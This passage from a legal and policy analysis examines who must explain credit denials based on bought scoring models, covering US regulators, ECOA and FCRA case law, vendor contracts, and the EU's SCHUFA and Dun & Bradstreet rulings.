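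### Apple Card: reasons for the regulator but not the customer

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent could not explain the difference. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, made the credit decisions, and New York's financial regulator investigated whether the bank had discriminated against women.

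The New York State Department of Financial Services analysed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants for its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (March 2021). It found that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and it found no evidence of intentional discrimination or unlawful disparate impact. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit records, for instance because only one was named on the mortgage.

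The Department also asked the bank to explain its decisions on the complainants. In every case the bank could identify the factors, such as income, debts, credit utilisation or missed payments. Goldman Sachs evidently had enough access to its model to give reasons, but the Department criticised it for leaving customers confused. The bank had rushed to launch the card and seemed unprepared for applicants whose terms surprised them.

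The Department noted that federal law requires lenders to explain only denials, so customers who had accepted a low limit had no right to reasons. Denying a request for a higher limit would have required an explanation, but Goldman Sachs made new customers wait six months before they could get an increase, which probably delayed any useful statement of reasons. The bank dropped the waiting period for appeals after the complaints spread. It also reviewed the files of the entrepreneur's wife and the wife of an Apple founder, and raised both women's limits to match their husbands'.

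The report is fairly strong evidence on discrimination because of the number of applicants, but much weaker evidence that the bank's reasons were accurate. The Department judged that the decisions appeared consistent with the bank's credit policy and that none of the factors was unlawful. It did not describe rerunning the model to see whether those factors had counted most. Anyone would expect income, debts and missed payments to explain a low credit limit, so an explanation citing them could have passed the same review even if it was wrong.

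The report also contains rare figures on what happens when a lender gives advice separately from its reasons for refusal. In June 2020 Apple and the bank started a programme in which they gave some refused applicants a list of steps, such as paying on time and reducing card debt, and promised to approve those who completed them. By the time of the report, more than 70,000 people had enrolled, nearly 5,000 had been approved, and almost a third of applicants were on track for approval within weeks. The programme was open only by invitation and had no comparison group, so some of these people might have qualified anyway. Still, a short list of steps that people can follow seems more useful than the dozens of changes that software proposed in the FinRegLab study.

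### What examiners asked banks in 2026

By 2026 examiners were asking banks about AI much more often. Reuters reported on 12 June that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun asking banks to map out their use of AI in higher-risk areas, including lending. The report, which ran in The Standard as *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, cited three unnamed people familiar with the examinations. One of them said AI now came up in every bank examination.

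Many of the questions concerned vendors. Examiners asked how a bank makes sure its vendors and their subcontractors meet the bank's standards. They also asked who could shut a system down, what data it could reach, and whether the bank could stop using a vendor's system if it suffered a safety breach. The sources described this as information gathering and said the regulators were not yet telling banks what to do.

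The report lists no questions about the reasons given in denial notices. A bank could answer every listed question well, with a good contract, a shutdown switch and an exit plan, without knowing whether its vendor's reason codes were correct. Examiners may ask about these reasons during consumer compliance reviews that the sources did not describe.

In the trade press article *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (Sexton, 2026), Peter Idziak, a lawyer who advises mortgage companies on compliance, recommends asking a vendor what data it trained its model on and how the model reaches its results. He says lenders need this information for the denial notice because they can't tell an applicant that "the AI said so". He also expects examiners to request records that lenders never used to have, such as transcripts of every call, and to search them with their own AI.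 Such transcripts could show whether staff told applicants something different from what the notice said.

State regulators supervise about 79% of American banks, usually alongside a federal agency. In September 2026 their umbrella group published a set of questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners can choose to use when inspecting AI, as Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. These materials could matter for small banks, because the federal guidance on models mostly leaves them out.

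More questions from examiners won't necessarily produce more formal findings. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that recent federal policies have made it harder to criticise a bank formally, and that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to scrap them. She was concerned about oversight of risks that AI makes worse, especially cyber risks. Under the same policies, an examiner who finds untested reason codes might raise the matter only in conversation and record nothing. A fall in formal criticisms would then be weak evidence that lenders' notices had become more accurate.

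Regulators may also be turning their attention elsewhere. In October, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) linked a further increase in scrutiny to fears for financial stability in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*. An inaccurate denial notice won't cause a bank to fail, though accuracy matters a good deal to someone refused a car loan.

### What firms report about themselves

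Surveys reach more firms than examinations do, but they depend on the firms' own accounts. In the United Kingdom, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published a survey of 118 financial firms in November 2024. Third parties supplied a third of the firms' AI uses, up from 17% two years earlier. 46% of firms said they partially understood the AI technologies they used, and 34% said they understood them completely. Firms mostly attributed their incomplete understanding to models they had bought.

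These figures are consistent with lenders knowing less about the models they buy than about their own, but they don't measure whether lenders can explain a particular refusal. The survey covered insurers and other firms as well as lenders, asked about every use of AI, and relied on firms to assess their own understanding. A bank might report a partial understanding because it can't read its vendor's code, even though it receives each factor's contribution for every applicant and sends accurate notices. Another might report a complete understanding after reading only the vendor's marketing material.

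The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, based *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), its report on the use of AI in finance, on interviews and documents. It interviewed seven federal regulators, six industry groups, three advocacy organisations, five research and consulting groups, four banks and credit unions, and three technology companies. GAO warns that their answers cannot be generalised to the whole industry.

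Some industry representatives told GAO they wanted regulators to clarify their expectations for explainability and adverse action notices. GAO published these findings on 19 May 2025, a week after the CFPB withdrew the two circulars that came closest to providing that clarity. Financial firms also told GAO that they were more cautious about using AI where explainability matters or where they were unsure how the rules applied. One large bank said a key reason banks avoid generative AI for underwriting is that it can produce false but convincing output.

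Technology companies reported more favourable figures. One said that approvals for women and people of colour had risen by 40% at credit unions using its model. According to another figure, AI cut the time and resources needed for credit decisions by up to 67%. Neither figure measures the accuracy of the reasons given to people who were still refused.

GAO also collected the regulators' own findings. The OCC reviewed the use of AI at seven large banks between 2019 and 2023. It issued no formal criticisms, and many of the banks managed their models satisfactorily. However, some had classified their machine learning models as low risk, so the banks might check them less often. All seven provided only limited information about their testing for bias.

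Outside that review, the OCC had issued 17 "matters requiring attention" (formal instructions to correct a deficiency) related to AI since its 2020 fiscal year. GAO doesn't break them down by subject, so all 17 could concern uses other than lending, such as fraud detection or customer service. The public can't look them up because examination findings are confidential.

These examinations, settlements and surveys show that some lenders lacked basic checks, but they don't show how often the reasons given for denials are wrong, either among lenders in general or among those that buy their models. None of them compared a sample of actual notices with the models that produced the denials and reported how many reasons were right. The CFPB examined the lenders' procedures, Massachusetts relied on internal records, and New York reviewed the bank's own account of its decisions.

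### Which regulators can examine a vendor

A banking regulator such as the OCC may be able to see a vendor's model even when the vendor's contract bars the bank from seeing it. GAO explains that when a vendor performs certain services for a bank, the banking regulators may examine those services as if the bank performed them on its own premises.

The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), which supervises credit unions, can examine how a credit union manages its vendors, but it can't examine the services those vendors provide.

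| | Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC | NCUA |
|---|---|---|
| Can review how a lender manages its vendors | Yes | Yes |
| Can examine the vendor's services directly | Yes, for certain services | No |
| Scope of guidance on models, as of May 2025 | All types of model | Models of interest rate risk only |

This power would probably help most with credit unions. NCUA officials, a credit union and a trade association told GAO that credit unions typically lack the resources to build AI systems, and they already use outside models for loan decisions. NCUA's guidance on models dated from 2016, and its examiners could consult the banking regulators' version as a best practice but did not have to follow it. GAO recommended that NCUA expand its guidance, and NCUA generally agreed.

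NCUA now has a web page, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, with resources for credit unions vetting AI vendors. These resources can help a credit union decide what to ask a vendor, but they don't require the vendor to answer.

GAO first recommended in 2015 that Congress consider giving NCUA authority over technology vendors, but Congress had not done so by February 2025. NCUA's chairman saw a risk that vendors might offer credit unions fewer or worse services, which could cause the credit unions financial and operational problems. This concern is reasonable for a small vendor with only a few credit unions as customers, but less convincing for a large vendor that also sells to banks, because banking regulators can already examine its services.

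Suppose the woman in the car loan case had applied to a credit union that used the same vendor, and had received the same score of 85. If she complained that the reasons in her notice were wrong, an NCUA examiner could ask the credit union for the vendor's tests. If the credit union had no contractual right to them, the examiner could criticise the contract but could not inspect the tests at the vendor.

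## United States disputes over who is liable

A refused applicant who thinks the reasons in her notice are false can also go to court. ECOA gives her a right to a statement of reasons "from the creditor", so the lender is the natural defendant. But the vendor has the model and the test results, so she may want to sue it too. She could argue that the vendor is itself a creditor, is a consumer reporting agency, or acted as the lender's agent. These arguments are weak against a company that only sells scores, but stronger against a vendor that rejects applicants itself or gathers its own data about them.

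### Bought software is no excuse

In the Sixth Circuit case *Tyson v. Sterling Rental* (2016), a car dealer tried to use another company's software as a defence and lost. Tyson bought a used car on credit in August 2013. The salesman entered her pay details into a finance company's program, which put her income at $1,817 a month, although her pay stubs showed about $900. The finance company noticed the discrepancy and declined to pay the dealer an advance on the loan. Two days after the sale, the dealer told Tyson to put down another $1,500, and she left without the car. She never received written reasons, and the salesman testified that the dealer never sent adverse action notices to anyone.

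The dealer argued that the finance company was the true creditor, and that using that company's copyrighted software and forms changed the dealer's status. The court rejected both arguments. The dealer had set the price, the interest rate and the payments, and it alone had decided to change the deal when the advance fell through. The judges also wrote that ECOA "would be a paper tiger" if creditors could escape liability by using someone else's program to prepare an application.

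The dealer had sent no notice, so the court didn't have to consider a lender that sends one containing a vendor's faulty reason codes. Its reasoning still applies to such a lender, because the duty belongs to the creditor whatever tools it uses. *AI Adverse-Action Requirements* (2022), a client briefing from the consultancy Federal Financial Analytics, drew the same conclusion from the CFPB's circular on complex algorithms. The circular has since been withdrawn, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it.

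### When a vendor is itself a creditor

Section 1002.2(l) of the CFPB's Regulation B defines a creditor as anyone who, in the ordinary course of business, "regularly participates in a credit decision", including by setting the terms of the credit. A company that takes over a loan is also a creditor if it took part in the decision. A business that only refers applicants to lenders, or selects lenders for them, is a creditor only under the rules against discrimination and discouragement, so it does not have to give notice.

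The Seventh Circuit's *Treadway v. Gateway Chevrolet Oldsmobile Inc* (2004) is the leading case on where participation begins. A car dealer sent Tonja Treadway a letter saying she was "pre-approved" for financing. The dealer had bought her name from a list of people who had recently filed for bankruptcy. It checked her credit report, concluded that no lender would accept her, and never sent her application to one, but it didn't tell her this.

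The dealer argued that a business that cannot grant credit cannot deny it. The judges pointed out that courts often deny requests they have no power to grant. By stopping the application, the dealer had made the credit decision itself. It also regularly set interest rates and reworked deals to get lenders to approve them. The court described a continuum from no participation, through referring applicants, to making the final decision, and said the duty to give notice starts somewhere along it. It thought the dealer's refusal to forward the application was probably enough by itself to trigger that duty. In Tyson's case, the Sixth Circuit agreed that even a middleman owes a notice if it regularly participates in credit decisions and takes the adverse action. Federal trial courts in Michigan have used the same framework.

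A vendor's position on this continuum depends mostly on who uses the score to decide the application. In the car loan case, the bank applied its own cutoff, so the vendor did little more than supply information. A fintech partner that takes applications for a bank and discards the weak ones before the bank sees them is much closer to Treadway's dealer. Only the partner knows that those people applied, so nobody else could send them a notice.

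Liability is harder to settle when the vendor chooses the pass mark or builds automatic refusals into its software. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2* gives applicants some help, because it treats a potential buyer of the loan as a creditor if the buyer influences the decision by indicating whether it will buy. An applicant could argue that a vendor whose software refuses people without any review has enough influence to be a creditor too. The vendor would reply that a loan buyer gives a yes or no on a particular loan with its own money at stake. That reply is good if the vendor sends only a score, but weak if it picked the pass mark.

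An applicant might also rely on ECOA itself, which defines a creditor to include anyone who regularly arranges credit. Regulation B exempts those who only arrange credit from the duty to give notice. The Seventh Circuit deferred to the regulation under *Chevron*, a doctrine that the Supreme Court abandoned in *Loper Bright*. A fintech that arranges loans for several banks could therefore face a new argument that ECOA requires it to give notices. The regulation has a fairly strong defence, since Congress expressly gave the agency power to write rules under ECOA. The argument would not apply to a vendor that sells scores but does not arrange credit.

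Under section 1002.2(l), a vendor that counts as a creditor can be liable for the bank's violation only if it knew or had reasonable notice of the act, policy or practice before it became involved in the transaction. Suppose the vendor's reason code correctly stands for occupation, but the bank's software prints "insufficient income" on the notice. The vendor would not be liable for that notice unless it already knew or had reasonable notice of what the bank's software did.

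The same limit protects the bank less. If the vendor sends a false code and the bank prints it, the inaccurate notice is the bank's own violation. The limit would protect the bank only from liability for a violation that was entirely its partner's, such as discarding applications without telling anyone, and only if the bank had no reason to know about the practice beforehand.

### One notice from several creditors

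Regulation B has a separate rule for people who apply to several creditors through a third party. Suppose the woman uses an online marketplace that sends her application to three banks. If she accepts an offer from one, the others don't have to notify her. If she ends up with no loan, every bank that refused her must notify her, either directly or through the marketplace.

Under the CFPB's comments, one notice can cover all three refusals if it names each bank and gives its address. The notice must either tell her that she can ask for the reasons or list each bank's main reasons and show which bank they came from. Even if all three banks bought the same score, a marketplace that printed a single list could be wrong about some of them, because their pass marks might differ and so might the leading reasons. One bank might also have refused her under its own income rule, which the vendor knows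 nothing about.

### When a vendor is a consumer reporting agency

The FCRA puts duties on companies that report on consumers, such as the credit bureaus. The definition quoted by the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, a law blog, covers a person who regularly engages in "assembling or evaluating" information on consumers "for the purpose of furnishing consumer reports to third parties". A scoring vendor evaluates information about an applicant and sends the result to a lender, so it seems to fit the definition. If the definition applied, the applicant could ask the vendor what it had on file about her and dispute any errors with it directly.

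The closest credit precedent went against this theory. Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from lenders, licenses a program called Desktop Underwriter that lenders use to find out whether Fannie Mae will buy a particular loan. According to Hudson Cook's *Ninth Circuit Rules Fannie Mae Not Consumer Reporting Agency Under FCRA* (2019), borrowers alleged that the program treated short sales (home sales for less than the mortgage debt) as foreclosures and that lenders turned them down as a result. The trial court held that Fannie Mae was a consumer reporting agency. The Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling in *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019), holding that even if Fannie Mae assembled or evaluated information through the program, it did not do so for the purpose of furnishing consumer reports.

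One judge on the *Zabriskie* panel dissented, and in an earlier case, *McCalmont v. FNMA*, a different panel of the same court had let borrowers proceed on the same theory, also over a dissent. But *Zabriskie* now binds federal trial courts in the western states, including the one hearing the most important new case.

On 20 January 2026 two job applicants sued Eightfold AI, whose software ranks candidates for large employers. Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) lists Microsoft and Chevron among Eightfold's customers and reports an allegation that the company compiles data scraped from online sources, including social media. Epstein Becker Green's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* describes an allegation that Eightfold scored each applicant's likelihood of success from 0 to 5. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action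 Over Data Use* (2026) reports that it also allegedly applied labels such as "team player" and "introvert" before any person had read the application. The plaintiffs argue that the scores and profiles are consumer reports, and that Eightfold gave applicants neither the disclosures the FCRA requires nor a way to dispute mistakes.

The plaintiffs filed in a California state court, and the case is now in federal court in the Northern District of California. Eightfold moved to dismiss it in April 2026, and the motion was still pending late that month. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), the company argues that employers build its software into their own systems for internal use, and that the software analyses information consumers provide. A ruling on the motion would decide only whether the allegations, if true, could amount to a violation.

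A win for the plaintiffs would matter for credit because the definition of a consumer reporting agency is the same in both fields. It would most affect vendors that collect their own data, such as from bank accounts or shopping records. A vendor that scores only the credit report and application sent by the bank can more plausibly argue that it supplies a tool for the bank's internal use. But it cannot use all of Fannie Mae's defence. Fannie Mae used its program to tell lenders which loans it would buy, whereas a vendor that buys no loans has no obvious purpose except to inform the lender about the applicant.

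Some of the Eightfold claims would not transfer to lending. The FCRA requires employers, but not lenders, to tell an applicant about a report and get written permission before obtaining it. The right to dispute errors would transfer, and it could help an applicant if the vendor had recorded a late payment that never happened. It would help much less if the data were right but the vendor's method had named the wrong factor, because the dispute process is meant to correct information about a person, not to review how a model weighed it.

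### When a vendor is the lender's agent

The best-known attempt to hold a software vendor liable for its customers' decisions also comes from hiring. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) recounts how Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants through Workday's platform. Every company rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

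Workday replied that it was not Mobley's prospective employer. In July 2024 the court let the case proceed because Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday was the employers' agent. That was enough because the federal employment statutes count an employer's agent as an employer, as Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* explains. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, the court relied heavily on the allegation that customers had handed Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates.

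In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for older applicants to pursue the age claim against Workday together. Workday had objected that its tools might work differently for each employer, but the court found that using its system to score, sort, rank or screen people was a common policy, as reported in Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). That objection would be even harder to make for a vendor that sells one credit model to many lenders.

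On 22 June 2026 the court dismissed some of the amended claims against Workday and kept others. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that it kept claims under California's discrimination law because Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools there. Commentators have sometimes exaggerated the importance of these orders. Bussing concluded in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that an earlier order, from March 2026, had changed very little. In July, Fellows (2026) still described vendor liability in *The Workday AI litigation moves forward* as a question that courts had yet to decide.

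An applicant for credit who copied Mobley's approach would run into several problems:

- ECOA's definition of a creditor covers people who extend or arrange credit and assignees who take part in the decision, but it doesn't mention agents.
- The Workday claims rest on disparate impact, which Regulation B stopped recognising in 2026. The CFPB has even removed a comment that neutral factors in a scoring system could be open to challenge under the effects test.
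- Mobley's claims are about discrimination. The federal statutes he relies on don't give rejected job applicants a right to reasons, so a victory for him would not establish that a vendor owes anyone an explanation.

The reasoning about delegation could still be useful. Whether a bank gave its vendor the job of rejecting applicants is nearly the same question that the court asked in Treadway's case. If it did, the vendor probably participates in credit decisions and is itself a creditor, so the applicant doesn't need agency law. Finding that the vendor was an agent would not release the bank either, because a business is normally liable for what its agents do on its behalf.

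States can add their own duties. Colorado, for example, passed a law in 2024 that covers developers of high-risk AI systems (Stapleton and Bomberger, 2026, *Developments in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Financial Services*). Such duties exist alongside ECOA and don't make a developer a creditor.

### Whether a wrong code is an inadvertent error

A bank that printed a vendor's wrong codes has one defence specifically for mistakes, which is that the error was inadvertent. Under CFPB's *§ 1002.16 Enforcement, penalties and liabilities*, a faulty notice is not a violation if it results from an inadvertent error. Regulation B defines an inadvertent error as a mechanical, electronic or clerical error that the creditor can show was unintentional and happened despite procedures "reasonably adapted to avoid such errors". The comments give calculation errors, computer malfunctions and printing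 errors as examples, and exclude errors of legal judgment.

The definition doesn't specify whether the error has to be the creditor's own. If a vendor's error can count, the outcome probably depends on what went wrong.

| What went wrong at the vendor | Is it an inadvertent error? |
|---|---|
| The server attached another applicant's codes to the score | Probably, as an electronic error |
| A typing slip put occupation under the code for income | Probably, as a clerical error |
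| Staff decided that "income" was an adequate label for occupation | Probably not, because someone chose the label and misjudged what the law requires |
| The software ranked factors by size of effect and listed one that had helped the applicant | Doubtful. The bank could call it a calculation error, but the software did what its designers intended |

In every row, the bank also has to prove that it had reasonable procedures. A bank that compared codes with credit reports and tested a sample each quarter could probably do so. A bank that had never asked how the vendor chose its codes, or whose contract forbade testing, would struggle. No rule now directly requires a bank to be able to validate its reasons, but a bank that can't may lose its best defence when the codes turn out to be wrong.

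The bank must also correct an error in a notice as soon as possible after discovering it. Under the comments, the bank need only correct errors in certain other records going forward, which suggests that notices already sent need fixing too. If a vendor's table had been wrong for a year, the bank would need the right reasons for everyone it refused in that time, and it could get them only if the vendor had kept the old versions of the model.

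### What a false reason costs

An applicant who wins can recover her actual losses, punitive damages of up to $10,000 and reasonable attorney's fees. In a class action, total punitive damages cannot exceed $500,000 or 1% of the creditor's net worth, whichever is less. If a bank worth $30 million sent wrong reasons to 20,000 people, the limit would be $300,000, or $15 each. For any bank worth more than $50 million, the limit is $500,000 however many people it misled. The settlement with Earnest in Massachusetts cost five times that, though it also covered other claims.

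Damages for actual losses have no cap, but the losses are hard to prove because the applicant would usually have been denied the loan even if the notice had been accurate. She might prove that she spent money fixing the wrong problem, or that she missed an error in her credit report that the true reason would have revealed. The award of attorney's fees makes a small claim worth a lawyer's time.

An applicant can also ask the court to order the lender to change its practices. The trial judge in Tyson's case thought only the Attorney General could seek an injunction, but the Sixth Circuit held that the Act allows applicants to seek one too. For a lender with a bad set of codes, complying with an order to test them and send new notices might cost more than the damages.

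### Proving that a reason is false

The bigger obstacle for an applicant is finding out that she has a case. Treadway believed, and alleged in her complaint, that the dealer had tried to get her a loan. She learned otherwise only during discovery, when each side in a lawsuit has to hand over evidence. By then the trial court had dismissed her FCRA claim, which was based on that mistaken belief. The Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal but told the trial court to let her amend the complaint, since she had the facts wrong only because the dealer had kept them from her.

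Treadway at least had other grounds for suing. An applicant given a false reason code receives a notice that looks normal. If it cites late payments and her credit report shows none, she can point to the contradiction. But if it cites utilisation when the real reason was her occupation, and she does use most of her credit, nothing available to her will show that the notice is wrong. Without a specific ground for doubting it, her complaint may never reach discovery.

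If it does, the bank may have only the score and the codes to hand over. She would have to subpoena the vendor, which would probably ask the court to restrict access to its trade secrets. This is the main practical reason to make the vendor a defendant, since it would then have to defend its codes and not merely answer a subpoena. She would also need an expert to recalculate the reasons, and the vendor's expert could choose a different but equally lawful reference applicant. She could fairly easily expose a factor that had no effect on her score, but would find it very hard to win an argument over whether utilisation should have ranked third or fifth.

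An applicant generally has five years to sue over a denial, but Consumer Compliance Outlook notes that lenders need to keep the records of a consumer application for only 25 months. After that, the bank may lawfully have thrown away the file that would show whether the reason codes were right.

### What a contract can move

A contract between a bank and its vendor can decide which of them pays for a mistake, but it can't take away the applicant's claim against the bank. In an indemnity, the vendor promises to reimburse the bank for losses caused by the vendor's reason codes. This promise is fairly cheap because of the limits on damages, and it gives the vendor little incentive to test its codes because few applicants will ever discover a false reason. The indemnity is also worthless if the vendor goes out of business.

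A right to audit does more for accuracy, because a bank that can test the reason codes, or have an independent validator test them, may find a fault before it has sent thousands of notices. The contract needs to mention the codes explicitly, since a general right to validate the model might cover only its predictions. The bank also needs notice when the vendor changes the model or the reference group, because either change can alter the leading reason.

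Regulators and loan buyers can give a bank more leverage in these negotiations. Barilone (2026) argues in *Your AI Vendor Can Be Wrong, Regulators Will Still Look at You* that bulletins from the OCC and from Freddie Mac, another large buyer of mortgages, have raised the requirements for validating outside models and for the contracts that cover them. He writes for mortgage servicers, which collect payments on existing loans. He overstates the OCC's role, because its guidance sets no enforceable standards. Freddie Mac's bulletin may matter more to a company that depends on Freddie Mac for business.

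Secrecy clauses in vendor contracts can make it harder for lenders to explain denials. After *Zabriskie*, another borrower, James Banneck, continued his own suit over Desktop Underwriter. According to the court's *Order Granting Motion for Summary Judgment*, he claimed that Fannie Mae had prohibited lenders from giving consumers a copy of the program's findings about them. He lost because Fannie Mae was not a consumer reporting agency, so the court did not need to decide whether such a ban would otherwise be lawful. Under ECOA, a lender could not rely on a ban like that to withhold a principal reason for a denial, so it would have to break either the contract or the law. A bank should therefore insist on exceptions for adverse action notices, examiners and court orders before it signs.

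Vendors have good reasons to keep their models secret. A model can take years to build, and a customer that learned its formula could stop paying for it or pass it to a competitor. Applicants who knew the exact weights might also rearrange their finances to raise their scores without becoming any safer to lend to. Lenders answer that they carry the liability and can't defend reasons they can't check. In 2022 Federal Financial Analytics expected lenders to demand far more from vendors, perhaps including proprietary information. It also warned that lenders might return to traditional scores, which would be somewhat less efficient and would disadvantage people whom those scores serve badly.

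Consumer advocates want the applicant to have rights against the vendor as well. In their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2018), the National Association of Consumer Advocates and National Consumer Law Center urged the Ninth Circuit to uphold the ruling that Fannie Mae was a consumer reporting agency. Their position is appealing when the vendor's software misread the borrower's history, because the lender may be unable to correct the error.

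A vendor has the strongest case for keeping its formula secret and the weakest for withholding the reasons for an applicant's denial, which its American customers must disclose by law. Its case is also weak for the input definitions and the table of codes. Each factor's contribution to each score is more sensitive, since a bank that collected these contributions for thousands of applicants could train a fairly good imitation of the model. The contract could let the bank use the contributions to check its notices but forbid it to build a model from them.

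## European rulings on who must explain a bought score

In the European Union, a refused applicant may be able to demand an explanation from the vendor. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to every "controller", meaning whoever decides why and how to use someone's personal data. A credit bureau that scores people for banks is a controller even if it doesn't lend money. But the GDPR gives its fullest right to an explanation only for automated decisions, and bureaus used to reply that the bank made the decision.

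### Two linked provisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A controller may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A controller relying on a contract or consent must at least let the person bring in a human, give their point of view and contest the decision.

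Article 15(1)(h) is part of the right of access, which lets people ask a controller what data it holds about them. If the controller makes automated decisions that Article 22 covers, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and likely consequences of those decisions for them.

These provisions work well when the same company calculates the score and makes the credit decision. When a bank buys the score from a credit bureau, the bureau can say that it didn't make the decision, and the bank can say that it doesn't know how the bureau calculated the score.

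### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA, a private German credit bureau, predicts a person's behaviour from how a group with similar characteristics behaved. The dispute in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. According to IHK Saarland, a chamber of commerce, SCHUFA had given the bank a score of about 86% for her and classed her as a clearly increased to high risk.

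The woman, known in the case as OQ, asked SCHUFA for the data it held about her and for the deletion of entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but cited trade secrecy in refusing to disclose which factors it had counted or how it had weighted them. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. In 2018 she complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who declined to act. She then challenged the commissioner in the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision.

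Article 22 sets three conditions, and the Court of Justice found that SCHUFA's scoring met all of them:

- There must be a decision. The judges read the word broadly enough to include calculating someone's creditworthiness as a probability.
- It must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, which the GDPR defines as the automated evaluation of personal characteristics.
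- It must affect the person significantly. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

The judges concluded that producing the score is the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, they reasoned, the bureau would owe the applicant no explanation because it had made no decision, and the lender could not give her one because it generally doesn't have the information. They were reasoning about lenders in general, and no court had found that OQ's own lender had tried and failed to explain the score. But their reasoning fits the bank in the car loan case. United States law makes that bank responsible for giving reasons it may not have, while the Court of Justice put the duty to explain on the bureau, which has the information.

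The ruling also affects whether a score is lawful, because Article 22 prohibits a score that counts as an automated decision unless an exception applies. SCHUFA could rely on a German law on scoring only if that law properly authorised such decisions, and the Wiesbaden court had serious doubts that it did. The Court of Justice left that question to the German judges.

It also left open how much a lender must rely on a score to "draw strongly" on it. A bank that refuses everyone who scores below 120 clearly does, while one whose loan officers read every file and often overrule the score probably doesn't. Many lenders are somewhere in between.

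The ruling is also less useful against some vendors than against bureaus. A vendor that runs a custom model on a bank's data and under its instructions may be only a "processor", the GDPR's term for a company that handles data on a controller's behalf. The right of access applies to controllers, so the applicant would have to ask the bank. The GDPR says the bank's contract must require the processor to help with such requests as far as possible, which puts the bank in a better position than an American lender whose contract has no such term.

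### What the bureau has to explain

OQ's case settled who must explain a score but not what the explanation must contain. A Vienna court referred that question to the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy enough.

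CK asked for an explanation, and Dun & Bradstreet replied that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score it sent her showed very good credit standing, which made the refusal harder to understand. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the company had not explained enough. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce that ruling, decided that the company had met its obligation, although the company had sent CK nothing more. She went back to court, and the judges appointed an expert to work out what information she needed.

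| What the expert thought CK should receive | How the Court of Justice dealt with it |
|---|---|
| The personal data used in the score | She must be able to understand which of her data the company used |
| The mathematical formula | A complex formula alone is not an adequate explanation, and the company need not always disclose the full algorithm |
| The value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value | No specific ruling |
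| A list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer | If the list contains other people's protected data, a court or authority decides how much she may see |

The Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, because its main purpose is to let people contest the decision. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. The company is not excused from explaining because the calculation is complicated. The CFPB reached the same conclusion about American lenders in a 2022 circular that it has since withdrawn.

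The word "actually" matters most for a bought score. If the phone company had received a different assessment from the one CK was shown, she was entitled to see the one the company received. Dun & Bradstreet would also have to explain how it reached that result and why it differed from the "equal weighting" result.

The judges suggested that a national court might find it enough to tell the applicant how far a change in her data would have changed the result. This is practical because anyone who can edit the inputs and rerun the model can produce such an explanation. But a company using this method should test changes in combination too, because correcting one factor at a time can miss a penalty that either of two factors can trigger on its own, as in the example from Shanklin and colleagues.

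### Who decides whether something is secret

Dun & Bradstreet argued that a trade secret excused it from telling CK anything more. Austrian law supported this argument because it generally denied access to data when access would endanger a business secret.

The Court of Justice ruled that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court. That body then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much she may see. The GDPR's preamble says that respect for trade secrets should not lead to "a refusal to provide all information", so a total refusal will be hard to justify.

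The procedure helps even when the applicant sees very little. She could rarely check an explanation's accuracy herself, but an authority with the formula and her data can recalculate the score and compare it with what the company told her. The authority needs expertise to do this, and the Vienna court had to appoint an outside expert just to list the necessary information. An authority with a small staff and thousands of complaints might accept an explanation that reads well without recalculating the score. Cryptographic proofs that keep a model secret could eventually reduce the work, but authorities can already demand the information they need.

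### German and Austrian courts after the rulings

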